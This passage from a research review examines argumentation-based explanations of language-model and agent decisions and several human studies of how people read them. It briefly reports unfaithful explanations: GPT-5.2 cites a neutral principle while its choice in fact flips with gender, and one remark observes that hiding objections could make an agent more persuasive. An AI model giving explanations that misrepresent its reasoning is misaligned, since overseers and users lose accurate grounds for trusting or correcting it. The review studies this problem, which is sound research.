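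Qnt-Arg did best overall, but it answered just 31 more questions correctly than the decision model. Based on a recalculation from the published percentages, 22 of these were Supreme Court cases, and taking the majority of five answers did even better on those cases, at 83.6 per cent against Qnt-Arg's 81.0. Qnt-Arg did no better than the decision model on the Oxford-style debates or the Wikipedia discussions.

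Argumentation helped most when the decision model was unsure. When that model gave one answer a probability of at least 0.8, the arguments corrected 25 errors but introduced 33.

The source of the arguments also mattered. With a neutral start and a single score for each argument and its link, Qnt-Arg still reached 72.37 per cent, compared with 64.64 per cent for Argumentative LLMs with the same settings. The most likely explanation for most of this gap is that Qnt-Arg based its arguments on the actual speakers.

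Han and colleagues then gave the Qnt-Arg arguments back to a language model and let it answer freely. It reached 73.92 per cent with only the text of the arguments, and 75.07 per cent with the full graph, all the scores and the decision model's starting score. The fixed rule therefore did better than a language model with the same information, and it is also easier to check.

One Oxford-style debate was about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport. The decision model gave the For side a score of only 0.385 for winning, but the arguments raised it to 0.526, correctly predicting a For win. The score would have been 0.492, just below the threshold, without two rebuttals. These were that emotional anecdotes are weak evidence about causes and that they may not persuade undecided voters. This is a useful explanation of the prediction, but it doesn't establish why the audience changed its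 mind.

### Fact checking with grounded semantics

Han and colleagues' second method, *Qlt-Arg*, checks facts using passages from the web. Each passage is an argument. The language model marks pairs that contradict each other, and a decision model called Jev scores each passage for credibility. The more credible passage in each marked pair attacks the less credible one. Since passages only attack less credible ones, the graph has no cycles. A program then computes the graph's grounded extension.

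The language model then receives all the passages with their credibility scores, along with a list of the passages in the extension, and answers freely. If two contradictory passages have equal scores, neither attacks the other, so both can enter the extension. Deleting attacks caused the same fault in the case of Hal's insulin.

In each cell below, the first figure is for five passages and the second for ten:

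| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no passages | 78.56 / 78.56 | 68.00 / 68.00 | 84.00 / 84.00 |
| Language model with passages | 76.92 / 78.23 | 76.50 / 78.00 | 84.42 / 83.00 |
| Decision model with passages | 75.94 / 76.27 | 79.50 / 80.00 | 86.50 / 86.00 |
| ArgRAG, an earlier quantitative method | 68.74 / 68.69 | 63.50 / 62.31 | 81.00 / 79.50 |
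| Qlt-Arg on every question | 79.05 / 80.33 | 75.88 / 77.89 | 81.00 / 82.00 |
| Qlt-Arg only if it rejects a passage | 77.09 / 78.40 | 78.00 / 80.50 | 87.50 / 84.00 |

When applied to every question, Qlt-Arg outperformed the language model given passages on CONFACT, whose questions have conflicting sources, but did worse on AVeriTeC and DeepFact-Bench. One likely reason is that the framework often accepted every passage and so had nothing to add. With ten passages, the grounded extension contained all of them in 73 per cent of CONFACT questions, 82 per cent of AVeriTeC questions and 94 per cent of DeepFact-Bench questions.

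Han and colleagues therefore tried using Qlt-Arg only when the extension left something out. This version beat the language model given passages in all six settings, by 0.17 to 3.08 percentage points. But they introduced the restriction after analysing results on these data sets, so it needs testing on new ones.

On CONFACT with ten passages, giving the language model only the extension, the list of accepted passages, lowered its score from 78.23 to 76.72 per cent. Giving it only the credibility scores raised the result to 78.52 per cent, and giving it both raised the result to 80.33 per cent.

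One question asked the model whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in the oesophagus of a man who ate it. A headline said that it had, but the article underneath attributed the tear to vomiting. The text had a credibility of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the text attacked the headline and kept it out of the extension. The model changed its answer from "yes" to "no", which was correct.

That attack may not explain the answer, because the model also received the passages and the credibility scores and was not required to follow the extension. To check whether the attack affected the answer, a deletion test would have to remove it from the input and repeat the question several times.

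### What a user can change

A system is *contestable* if people can dispute part of its reasoning and the result responds predictably. Freedman and colleagues prove two contestability properties for DF-QuAD. First, raising the base score of an argument for a claim never weakens the claim, and raising the base score of an argument against it never strengthens it. Second, the same is true of adding arguments for or against the claim.

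In their example, the system wrongly classified a claim as false because of a fallacious objection with a score of 0.9. When a user lowered the score to 0.5, the answer changed to "true". *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) provides an interactive version in which users can change scores or add their own arguments.

Yin and colleagues work backwards from the result that the user wants. In their framework, each attack and support also has a weight. Their program calculates how sensitive the final strength is to each weight, then adjusts the weights step by step until the strength reaches the target. The method worked well on artificial graphs, but it can reach a wrong answer as easily as a right one, so the user still needs a good reason for each change.

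These corrections apply to only one graph, so the model may write the same bad objection and give it the same high score the next time someone asks a similar question.

### Corrections that carry over to later cases

Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, address this with *ArgEval*, a system that reuses its graphs. They test it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The system works as follows:

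1. A language model reads clinical guidelines and lists the possible treatments.
2. It writes a general graph for each treatment, with scores and with a condition for each argument. For example, one argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves an especially critical part of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of everyday functioning.
3. For each new patient, the model extracts the relevant facts from a description.
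4. A program removes the arguments whose conditions do not hold and calculates a score for each treatment using DF-QuAD.

A correction can therefore affect later patients, depending on what the user changes:

| What the user changes | What changes afterwards |
|---|---|
| A fact about this patient | This patient's scores |
| An argument or its base score | Scores for every patient who meets its condition |
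| The definition of a fact that the model extracts | Extraction, and possibly scores, for later patients |
| The list of treatments | The options available for later patients |

Dejl and colleagues call a method *globally contestable* if disputing one case can improve the method's results on others. Their test used nine treatments and 360 invented patients, one for each combination of four ages, three results of a genetic test, five levels of functioning, three tumour locations and two sexes. They used rules that an oncologist had reviewed to label each treatment "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended" for each patient.

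The table shows the versions that best matched the labels, along with the worst version of ArgEval. "Ranking" measures how well the order of the treatments agreed with the labels, where 1 is a perfect score. The last column shows how much text the model generated, in millions of tokens (words or parts of words).

| Model and method | Label match | Ranking | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, direct scores | 0.878 | 0.958 | 6.59 |
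| gpt-oss-20b, new graphs for each patient | 0.868 | 0.963 | 19.89 |
| gpt-oss-20b, ArgEval, best | 0.849 | 0.942 | 1.93 |
| gpt-oss-20b, ArgEval, worst | 0.443 | 0.929 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-30B, direct scores | 0.863 | 0.953 | 5.44 |
| Qwen3-30B, new graphs for each patient | 0.862 | 0.974 | 21.73 |
| Qwen3-30B, ArgEval, best | 0.882 | 0.977 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3-30B, ArgEval, worst | 0.628 | 0.896 | 1.36 |

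The best version of ArgEval matched the alternatives at a much lower cost, but the results varied widely with the settings. An error in a general graph affects every patient the graph applies to. Versions in which the model also scored the treatment did especially badly, perhaps because a generally good treatment can be wrong for a particular patient. The same choice had usually improved accuracy in Freedman and colleagues' experiments.

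The label match is also lenient. Scores from 0.5 to 1 match "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 match "maybe", and 0 to 0.5 match "not recommended". If these ranges include their end points, a program that always returned 0.5 would match every label, so the ranking is an important second check.

To test contestability, Dejl and colleagues took a version with a label match of 0.801 and corrected its recommendations for one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus. It had ranked surgery and high-dose radiotherapy too highly. For radiotherapy, they slightly raised the scores of the two objections and lowered those of the four supporting arguments. For surgery, the graph already contained the right objections, but the model had not applied them to this patient, so they clarified two definitions.

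Across all patients, the label match rose to 0.878, or about 250 more correct labels out of 3,240, and the ranking score rose from 0.965 to 0.978, so one set of corrections can help many patients. But the researchers knew the correct labels, and they report only this one case. A clinician's mistaken correction would affect other patients just as easily, so a hospital would need to test each change on other patients before adopting it.

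### What the graph does not show about the model

Freedman and colleagues describe their explanations as faithful, and Dejl and colleagues make the same claim for ArgEval. The claim is correct for the step from the graph to the result, which anyone can repeat by hand, but it does not cover the earlier stages, in which the model writes and scores the arguments. The graph does not show why the model scored an argument at 0.85, or why it wrote that argument and omitted another. A model could be biased towards an answer from the start and write only a weak objection to it, and the calculation would still be correct.

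ArgEval reduces this problem because the model writes the general arguments before it sees any patient, so it cannot tailor them to an answer it already favours for a particular person. It can still misread the guidelines or the patient's description.

Another language model can check the graphs, but it makes mistakes of its own. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, used one to look for structural defects, such as arguments that support each other in a circle. It found nearly all the planted defects but wrongly flagged 11 of 112 correct graphs. On about 6 per cent of the correct graphs, its verdict changed when it was given the same input again. An ordinary program can check for these structural defects exactly, but it cannot assess whether an argument is sound or its base score is reasonable.

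Research on models' explanations of their own answers gives some idea of how far to trust the arguments they write. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on questions about health, business and ethics. Other models tried to predict how each one would answer a slightly different question, first without its explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

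(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An increase from 70 to 80 per cent, for example, would score about 33 per cent. The models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, and a model's own explanations were more useful than those other models wrote for it. So the explanations contain information about how a model decides, but between 5 and 15 per cent of them led every predictor to the wrong answer.

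In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. In an argumentation framework, the principle would have appeared as a reasonable objection to swerving, and nothing in the graph would have indicated that gender mattered.

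*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a more direct test, removing individual steps from a model's written reasoning. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18 per cent of the steps were necessary for the answer. In o4-mini, a model trained to reason, 74 to 88 per cent were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24 per cent on medical questions. As with the parcel robot's backup reasons, an unnecessary step may still have contributed to the answer.

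According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, so developers' own reports do not settle whether a model's explanations are faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give different answers and explanations each time it receives the same input, so one run is weak evidence. A reasonable test for argument graphs would be to generate the graph several times from the same input, then change a detail that should not matter, such as the patient's sex, and see whether the arguments or scores change more than they did between runs on the same input.

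### Language models that choose actions

The evidence on an agent's actions comes from an experiment that did not use argumentation frameworks. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. The researchers interrupted it at many points and made it choose immediately, to see which move its reasoning so far led to.

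In the median decision, the favoured move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text included an explicit commitment to a move, it almost always came after this point, by a median of 523 tokens. An explanation based on the end of the text could therefore give reasons that the model wrote after its choice had settled.

The reasoning still affected the action. When the researchers inserted the start of the reasoning from a different decision, the model's choice tended to follow the inserted text. But in three examples, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

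A framework that contained the argument "the way is blocked" would have given a good reason not to make that move, but it could not have explained why the model made it. A framework could explain the decision if it determined the decision, as the delivery robot's framework does, and the model only supplied the arguments.

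## Do these explanations help the people who receive them?

A faithful explanation may not help the person who receives it. To find out whether it does, we have to decide what counts as help. After an explanation, people may trust the agent more, do better at a task that involves it, or predict its behaviour more accurately. One of these can improve without the others. For example, a person can avoid colliding with a delivery robot by stepping aside whenever it tells them to, but have no idea which route it will take next. Greater trust also leaves people worse off if the robot is faulty.

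In *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction*, Raymond, Gunes and Prorok (2019) measured performance with a game in which people and software agents share a space under the same rules.

### How the players decide who gives way

When two players are about to collide, one of them has to give way. In the simplest version of the game, each player has a rank and is either "tasked" or not, and there are two rules:

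- You have right of way if your rank is higher than the other player's.
- You have right of way if you are tasked and the other player is not, whatever your ranks.

Raymond and colleagues turn these rules into a framework with three arguments. *Claim* is "I should have right of way", and *Rank* and *Tasked* stand for the first and second rules. Both attack *Claim*, and *Tasked* also attacks *Rank* because the second rule overrides the first. All the players share this framework, which Raymond and colleagues call a *culture*.

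The framework contains no facts about particular players. Each argument therefore has a *verifier function*, which returns true or false for the player who wants to use the argument. The function for *Rank* compares the two ranks, and the one for *Tasked* checks that the player is tasked and the opponent is not. The one for *Claim* always returns true. The functions rely on what the player knows, so a misinformed player could use a false argument.

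The players then take turns in a dialogue. Each reply has to pass its verifier function and attack the opponent's last argument, and a player wins when the opponent has no reply. Suppose player 1 has rank 2 and is tasked, while player 2 has rank 4 and is not tasked:

1. Player 1 opens with *Claim*.
2. Player 2 replies with *Rank*, because 4 is higher than 2.
3. Player 1 replies with *Tasked*. Nothing attacks *Tasked*, so player 1 wins and player 2 gives way.

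If player 2 opens with *Claim* instead, player 1 replies with *Tasked* and wins immediately. The framework alone could not settle this, because its grounded extension, {*Tasked*}, excludes *Claim* whichever player makes it. We also need the dialogue to know who is using each argument. If both players have the same rank and tasked status, neither rule applies, and whoever opens the dialogue wins.

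After the dialogue, the program builds a hint from the winner's last argument and one of the loser's arguments. In the first dialogue these are *Tasked* and *Rank*, so the hint is that player 1 has priority because it is tasked, even though player 2 has a higher rank. In the second dialogue, the loser's only argument is *Claim*, so the hint does not mention rank.

Chance can also affect the hint, because the agents choose at random among the arguments available to them. If player 1 were tasked and had the higher rank, it could answer player 2's *Claim* with either rule, and the hint would include whichever rule it used. If player 1 opened the dialogue, player 2 would have no reply, so there would be no losing argument to include. The winner's reason is faithful to the dialogue that took place, but another dialogue about the same conflict could produce a different reason.

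### Playing with and without hints

In the game, called Busy Barracks, the player has to cross a grid that also contains eight agents, four of which have right of way over the player. The player starts with 50 units of fuel and loses one for each turn, five for each collision and one for every ten seconds. The score is the fuel left at the end.

Players can see each agent's planned path and properties, and they have the rules on a sheet of paper. Agents with priority keep going, and the others change course. A player who misjudges the rules will either collide with an agent or make an unnecessary detour. The hints add no facts, so a careful player could work out everything in them.

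Raymond and colleagues recruited 35 students and staff at their university and gave each one of three sets of rules. Eleven played with two rules (easy), twelve with four (medium) and twelve with nine (hard). Everyone played one round with hints and one without, and the researchers alternated which came first.

The main tests compared how much the hints changed each group's results. In the table, H and U are test statistics, and p is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference:

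| Change with hints | All three groups | Easy and medium | Easy and hard | Medium and hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | H = 11.63, p = 0.003 | U = 48.5, p = 0.147 | U = 11.5, p = 0.0004 | U = 34.0, p = 0.015 |
| Collisions | H = 9.83, p = 0.007 | U = 72.5, p = 0.346 | U = 111.5, p = 0.002 | U = 112.5, p = 0.008 |
| Time | H = 3.61, p = 0.16 | not reported | U = 94.0, p = 0.04 | not reported |
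| Perceived challenge | H = 10.28, p = 0.005 | U = 92.0, p = 0.056 | U = 116.5, p = 0.001 | U = 101.0, p = 0.047 |

The hints improved scores, reduced collisions and lowered the game's perceived difficulty more under the hard rules than under the easy or medium ones. The evidence on time is weaker, because the test across all three groups found no significant difference.

In two further tests comparing rounds with and without hints, scores were higher with hints under the hard rules (U = 36.0, p = 0.019) but lower with hints under the easy rules (U = 88.0, p = 0.03). One plausible reason for the lower scores is that reading a hint takes time, which uses fuel, and people can apply two rules quickly without help.

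The interviews fit this pattern. Six of the eleven people with the easy rules said the hints were not useful. With the medium rules, four of the twelve said the same, and five used the hints to check their own reasoning. With the hard rules, nine of the twelve found the hints very useful and mainly relied on them.

### Better play or better understanding?

The groups were small, and the pairwise tests were one-sided, so they could detect a difference in only one direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, to about 0.06 for the lower scores with hints under the easy rules and about 0.08 for the difference in time. Neither would meet the usual threshold of 0.05, but the improvement under the hard rules still would, at about 0.04. The tests on scores also treated the two rounds as if different people had played them, although the same people played both.

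A more important limitation is that no group received only "give way" or "keep going" as hints. Such hints would also have spared people from applying nine rules, and would have been quicker to read. The hard group may have improved because the hints showed who had priority, not because they gave reasons. The nine people who mainly relied on the hints may have treated them as instructions.

The agents also never made mistakes, so trusting them to follow the rules was always safe. The results therefore cannot show whether the arguments would help people notice when an agent misapplies a rule.

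To play well, participants had to predict whether an agent would give way, but the hint was on the screen when they did so. Testing whether participants had learned how the agents decide would require new encounters without hints. The design came close to this, because some participants played first with hints and then without them. But Raymond and colleagues report checking for an effect of order only in the questionnaire answers, not in the scores.

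### Does confidence return when an objection fails?

A hint that names a losing argument helps only if the recipient understands why the argument lost. More generally, explanations based on argumentation assume that people will draw roughly the same conclusions from a set of attacks as the semantics produces.

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested this with chains of three arguments, such as:

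- A: The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
- B: Alex's car got a new battery today, so the battery is working.
- C: The garage was closed today, so the car did not get a new battery.

Twenty people in Dubai rated A's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true) in six examples of this kind. The average rating was 5.9 when they saw only A, 4.0 when they also saw B, and 5.2 when they saw all three. C restored only part of the confidence that B had removed. In Dung's model, however, A is accepted just as fully with B and C present as it is alone.

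A second experiment with 47 people compared this chain with the pattern in the monitoring example, where two rival arguments each defend a third. Preferred semantics accepts the third argument, but grounded semantics does not. People's confidence recovered about as much in this pattern as in the chain, whether or not they thought one rival argument was better than the other. Rahwan and colleagues take this as evidence for preferred semantics.

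These findings also suggest that an agent may be more persuasive if it doesn't reveal an objection, even one it can answer. This is a reason not to judge explanations by how much confidence they produce, since an explanation that hides the rejected arguments might convince more people but give them less information.

Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, repeated the first experiment with 130 people, 103 of whom finished it. The average rating was again lower with all three arguments (5.21) than with A alone (5.61).

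They then tested two versions of a possible explanation, that seeing one objection makes people think of others. If surprise was the cause, presenting all three arguments together should have raised the final rating, but the average was 5.12, not significantly different from 5.21. In a third experiment, participants first read general statements of what could count for and against the conclusion. This raised their ratings both before and after the objection, but the drop between them remained. Neither result supports the explanation, so the cause of the incomplete recovery is still uncertain.

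### Do people see the same attacks?

People may also disagree with the researchers about which arguments attack which. In the car example, the researchers intended B to attack A and C to attack B, with no attacks in the other direction. But if one person says the battery is new and another says the car never got one, a listener might reasonably think each statement counts against the other.

Cramer and Guillaume checked this in two pilot studies, reported in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (2018). Students judged Rahwan and colleagues' one-way attacks to be one-way only 17 per cent of the time, and experts in argumentation did so 44 per cent of the time. Most of the judgements were that the attacks were mutual. If B and C attack each other, there are two preferred extensions, {A, C} and {B}, so A is only credulously accepted and lower confidence in it would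 be reasonable.

This matters for agents too, because a designer may model a conflict as a one-way attack when the recipient thinks the two arguments attack each other. The recipient will then wonder why the agent treated the conflict as settled.

For their main experiment, Cramer and Guillaume chose arguments whose direction of attack was clearer. In one set, an old encyclopaedia says that a substance is an enzyme, and a later article denies it. Two studies published after the article correct it but contradict each other about whether the enzyme is biologically active.

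The 130 students who took part judged each argument alone, discussed it in a small group, and then gave a final answer of their own. They saw one of three patterns:

- *Simple chain* (45 students): most accepted A and C and rejected B, as all the standard semantics do.
- *Two rival defenders* (60 students): this is the monitoring pattern. For A and B, the two arguments on which the semantics differ, preferred semantics matched 100 per cent of answers about science, 97.5 per cent about calculation tools and 67.5 per cent about news reports. Grounded semantics matched 0, 2.5 and 27.5 per cent.
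- *Three defenders in a cycle* (25 students): three arguments attack each other in a circle, all three attack B, and B attacks A. Grounded and preferred semantics leave everything undecided and matched only 12 per cent of answers about A and B. CF2 semantics, which picks one argument from the circle and so rejects B and accepts A, matched 56 per cent. The other 32 per cent matched neither.

The last result comes from few people and a single set of arguments, but it suggests that an agent may have trouble explaining a conflict it could not resolve. If the agent says it left an objection undecided because the replies to it conflict, some people will think the objection has failed, since every reply rejects it.

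People also used their own knowledge. In the simple chain about news reports, only 40 per cent of participants accepted A, although it is accepted under all the standard semantics. Its claim was that Donald Trump had shot a lion, and Cramer and Guillaume suspect that some found this implausible.

Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022) report in *Reasoning on conflicting information* that people's judgements about whether attacks exist, and in which direction, fit the theory. The number of participants, the patterns and the tasks match those of the 2018 experiment, so their result is probably not independent evidence.

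### Two ways of judging a larger graph

In *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, Cramer and Guillaume (2019) used a fictional setting to reduce the influence of background knowledge. Sixty-one students imagined looking for treasure on an island where the inhabitants accuse one another of being untrustworthy. An accusation attacks whatever the accused person says, so the direction of each attack is clear. The twelve frameworks contained 60 arguments in total, and each student judged half of the frameworks, again with a group discussion before the final answer.

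The table shows how often three of the semantics matched the students' answers:

| Semantics | All 61 students | 49 consistent students | 27 who departed from grounded semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 74.97% | 82.79% | 73.09% |
| Preferred | 68.42% | 75.17% | 73.70% |
| CF2 | 75.46% | 82.24% | 79.75% |

Students count as "consistent" if more than 80 per cent of their answers followed some basic rules, such as rejecting an argument if they had accepted one that attacks it. Three other semantics the researchers tested did worse than CF2 in every column.

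Grounded and CF2 semantics matched the students' answers about equally well overall, but of the 49 consistent students, 22 gave answers in line with grounded semantics and the other 27 were closer to CF2. Two people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same graph even when both reason carefully.

The result for grounded semantics is less impressive than it looks, because grounded semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. Someone who ticked "undecided" every time would match it on 80 per cent of them. Cramer and Guillaume acknowledge that this may have been an easy strategy for a difficult task. The last column, however, puts grounded semantics at a disadvantage, because the researchers selected those students for departing from it.

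The students had help that recipients of an explanation may not get. They saw a diagram of the attacks, and the instructions explained how to judge three simple cases. In one of these, two arguments attack each other, and both should be judged undecided. So the experiment shows how people reason after a short lesson in reading these graphs.

In *SCF2*, Cramer and van der Torre (2019) used such findings and formal principles to propose a new semantics that fits what people consider rational. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues warn against changing a theory of good reasoning just because people reason differently. People are often bad at probability, for example, but that does not make probability theory wrong. The same caution applies to an agent's decisions, but when the agent explains them, it has to consider how people will interpret the explanation, whether or not they are right.

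### Trust, performance and prediction

*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) describes a study of Bayesian optimisation, a method by which a program chooses what to try next. Explanations increased overall trust whether they used rules, visuals or language, but they did not consistently increase how understandable and predictable people found the system.

A study of agents found less benefit. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation. One of his examples is an agent that fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

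- It wanted coffee from the kitchen.
- It had its own card.
- A colleague's card was also available.
- Ann, whose office has better coffee, was out.
- It preferred using its own card to borrowing one.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

If someone asks why the agent used its own card *instead of the colleague's*, the explanation reduces to the agent having its own card and preferring to use it. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred contrastive answers like this one, and that these answers increased their trust, their sense of understanding and their confidence that the system was correct. But he found no clear benefit from giving an explanation at all, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. These agents do not use argumentation frameworks, but the result suggests caution about presenting a whole extension.

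Trust is useful only if people withhold it when the system is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) therefore reports accuracy and false trust separately for people judging a language model's answers. People who could not solve a problem themselves did much better with any of three kinds of explanation than with the solution alone. People who already knew the answer needed an explanation less, because they could check the model's answer themselves. Similarly, hints in Busy Barracks helped most when the rules were hard to apply.

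Other researchers directly measure how well people predict agents' actions. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants answered questions about what a group of trained agents would do. They answered significantly more questions correctly with the researchers' explanations, which showed how the agents' tasks depended on one another, than with a baseline that described each agent separately. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 people predicted an agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. They also ranked the explanations by helpfulness, so the researchers could check whether the higher-ranked explanations were the ones that improved predictions.

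Neither study of prediction used argumentation. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) did, but it compared different kinds of argument. Experts gave the highest plausibility ratings to simple arguments about which features supported a diagnosis, and lower ratings to arguments that ruled out other diagnoses and to counterfactual arguments, which describe what would have changed the result. Both lower-rated kinds mention alternative diagnoses, so including the rejected options did not make the explanations more convincing. In most cases, the experts said they would not use the generated explanations to justify a decision to a colleague.

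Busy Barracks could provide a more direct test of whether arguments help. One group would get no hints, another would get only the instruction to give way or keep going, a third would get the winning argument, and a fourth would get both the winning and losing arguments. Everyone would then predict, without hints, who gives way in new encounters, including some between two agents. If the groups given arguments predicted better than the group given only instructions, they would have learned something from the arguments about how the agents decide. Adding a few agents that break the rules would show whether the same people can also tell when not to trust an agent.
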